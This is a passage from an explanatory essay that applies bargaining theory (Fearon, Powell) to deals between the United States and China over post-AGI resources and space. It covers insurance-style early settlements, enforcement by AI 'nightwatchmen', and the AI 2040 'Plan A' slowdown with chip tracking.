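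A state may also fight to avoid the cost of staying armed. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Suppose power in the example is not shifting and each side holds half. A side that had to spend more than 0.05 a year on deterrence forever would then do better by fighting, if victory let it stop spending.

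More information does not solve these problems. Powell points out that during 1939 Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted and that it would not concede his demands. If ignorance of each other's aims had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a deal easier.

### When the thing in dispute is a source of power

Resources in space could also shift power, because whoever held more energy and material could build more computers and weapons. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem for territory. In each round, one state proposes a new division of the territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state has, the more likely it is to win the next war.

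Fearon finds that if the second state's chance of winning changes smoothly with territory, it does not fight at once, even though waiting makes it weaker. Each round, the first state takes little enough land that a war over it is not worthwhile for the second. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost the second state as much as one round's income from all the land. The first state then takes one-hundredth of the total land each round. Starting from an even split, it holds all the land after 50 rounds without a war.

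The process can also stop before either state disappears. If extra land has little effect on a state's odds of winning a war, the two states end up near an even division. If the effect is large, the state that starts with more land gradually takes nearly all of it.

War becomes possible if a small concession causes a jump in power, as when a state gains a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, any jump can be enough if the states are patient. Powell objects that this is because the model makes the losses from war negligible compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of everything, only a large jump leads to fighting. When that fraction is one-tenth, the jump must again be about 11 percentage points.

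Most of the steps towards a decisive technological advantage may change little, but the last one could let the leader disarm everybody else. In that case, the risk of war would be greatest just before the last step, if the follower could see it coming.

### Insurance between rivals

All this assumes that everyone knows who will lead. Rivals who do not yet know have a reason to make a deal, but they would lose that reason once they found out. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

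Forethought's main case is the United States and China, each of which expects a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage. Without a deal, the winner takes nearly all future resources. Suppose each country's utility is the square root of its share. The race then gives each an expected utility of ½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the resources (√0.25 = 0.5). Both countries therefore prefer a deal to the race if it guarantees each of them between 25 and 75 per cent. As with conflict under diminishing returns, this is true even if the race uses up no resources.

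Forethought assumes stronger risk aversion in its own calculation, where utility is the logarithm of resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and each country would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. Both countries would then accept any split from 1 to 99 per cent. The table compares the two assumptions. The surplus is what remains after each country receives the smallest guaranteed share it would accept.

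| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's acceptable shares, square-root utility | Surplus, square-root utility | Surplus, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 81% to 99% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 90% to 99.8% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 98% to 99.99% | 2% | 9% |

Both countries prefer an even split to the race if the favourite's chance of winning is below about 92 per cent with logarithmic utility, or 71 per cent with square-root utility. A country that values resources in proportion to their amount will not accept less than half at even odds. If both countries value resources this way, they gain from a deal only what the race would have wasted.

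Where the two would settle within the acceptable range depends on whether the race determines their disagreement payoffs or serves as an outside option. The race continues while they bargain, so it decides what they get if they never agree. If it will be over soon, its expected payoffs are close to the disagreement payoffs. With square-root utility and a 90 per cent chance of winning, the favourite then gets about 92 per cent, compared with only 81 per cent if the race were an outside option.

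Forethought argues that the two sides should settle as early as possible. New evidence may move the odds either way, but on average it reduces the surplus. If the odds are even today and next year's evidence will make one side or the other a 90 per cent favourite, the square-root surplus will fall from 50 to 18 per cent.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which next year's evidence will change to either 70 or 90 per cent. With logarithmic utility and an equal division of the surplus, it gets 58 per cent if it settles now and either 53 or 70 per cent if it waits, an average of 61.5 per cent. But China can offer it 61.5 per cent now, and both prefer that to waiting. China accepts a smaller share now to avoid the risk of having to accept 30 per cent later.

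Forethought also expects earlier deals to be fairer, because parties that do not yet know who will be strong have reason to choose terms that work well for them whether they end up strong or weak. Once they know, they will bargain from their threats and outside options. In practice they would know something about their chances early on, so this argument is strongest when the odds are close to even.

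### Would the winner keep the deal?

In a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, a reader objects that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Powell's condition shows why a deal for equal shares could fail in the same way. The winner would have to hand over half the future when it could keep everything. Sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter it from breaking the deal, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it.

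Forethought considers several ways to hold the winner to its word:

- The two powers could grow at the same pace, with each retaliating against small violations by the other. Each would have to be able to observe the other's strength, and no single violation could be decisive.
- Each could give AI systems the authority to punish a violation, or to damage its own side if it broke the deal.
- They could jointly build an AI-controlled military force strong enough to enforce the terms.
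- They could merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, or develop the most advanced AI together.

If both sides grow at the same pace, neither gains a lead, which avoids the commitment problem. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences are precedents, but a secret AI project would be harder to find than missiles. A self-punishing system instead makes the leader's outside option worse. If a winner could take everything but had promised to keep only half, the system would have to destroy more than half of what the winner took to deter it from breaking the promise. The other side would also need to verify that the system would do so. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not".

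A more modest deal could cover only the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But if one side expects to be much stronger at the review, the short deal loses most of its value as insurance, and both sides may race to be stronger by then.

Enforcement would be harder still across space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach nearby galaxies, too late for anyone there to prevent it. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that would stay stronger than the colony the probe founded. This "nightwatchman" would protect property, prevent extreme suffering and, if the parties wished, enforce contracts between colonies. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward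 a great future* suggests a similar system as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

A working nightwatchman would solve the commitment problem by removing conquest as an outside option. But the parties would have to trust it completely. If every copy had the same design, one fault could affect all of them, and if the designs differed, some would be more likely to fail. The parties could also lock in bad rules. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only a narrow code. Even with such guarantees, the two powers would have to install it before either had a decisive lead, because a power with such a lead would gain little by agreeing.

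### Plan A and the division of space

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says the delay is also meant to stop a small group from gaining unprecedented power.

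Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes terms that do not rely on trust. The two countries would track an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, move them to data centres both could inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI at the same time. They would also restrict AI-driven growth to zones both could monitor. If one economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, the first would be nine times as large as the second after ten years.

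China would have reason to accept an enforced tie because it is behind. The leader's reason to agree is less clear, but according to the plan, it is that a race could end in disaster for both. Suppose the leader would win a race with probability 0.8 if nothing went wrong, but there is an even chance that the race would leave both with nothing. If both value resources in proportion to their amount, the disagreement payoffs are 0.4 and 0.1, and the leader gets 0.65 from a deal instead of the 0.8 it would get without the danger. A shared danger makes the terms more equal, but it does not produce a tie unless disaster is nearly certain or the leader also dislikes risk.

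The plan does not assume the deal would last forever. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. By the plan's estimate, a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips. The two countries would therefore have to use the delay to reach a more durable settlement.

That settlement includes the division of space, which was moved to an epilogue and a supplement. The supplement, as quoted in Forethought's post on nightwatchmen, suggests that probes carry a nightwatchman to stop colonies from seizing "space resources that belong to others". *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the epilogue's rules for ownership because people could sell their claims to galaxies, which could leave those who were rich before advanced AI permanently owning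 far more of space.

The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide the division, they will compete for position instead of working to reduce risk. The critic replies that people will compete just as hard if they expect their present wealth to decide it. The critic would prefer shares that nobody can sell, or a division that leaves most of space for later rounds. Later rounds have the same weakness as a 20-year treaty, because whoever is strongest by then may dictate the terms. *on owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive. A reader replies there that they might, and that this possibility is worth planning for.

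The hardest objection is that an enforceable deal with an autocracy could protect its rule over an enormous number of people in its part of space forever. Better enforcement would make this worse. But without a deal, there is a race that the autocracy might win. If the odds are even, an equal split gives it half of space for certain and a race gives it a 50 per cent chance of all of it, so the expected amount is the same. People who most fear a single ruler over everything should prefer the deal, but those who think any permanent dictatorship is intolerable may prefer the race, because it offers an even chance of avoiding one.

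Forethought favours sharing, partly because two systems would allow comparison and trade between different moral views, while one autocrat could impose a single set of values on everyone. A nightwatchman could also enforce a ban on extreme cruelty in every colony, so giving a rival a share need not mean giving it unlimited power. Sharing on this condition seems better than an unconditional grant or a race, but the rival would have to accept the ban, and it has more reason to accept it while it might still lose everything.
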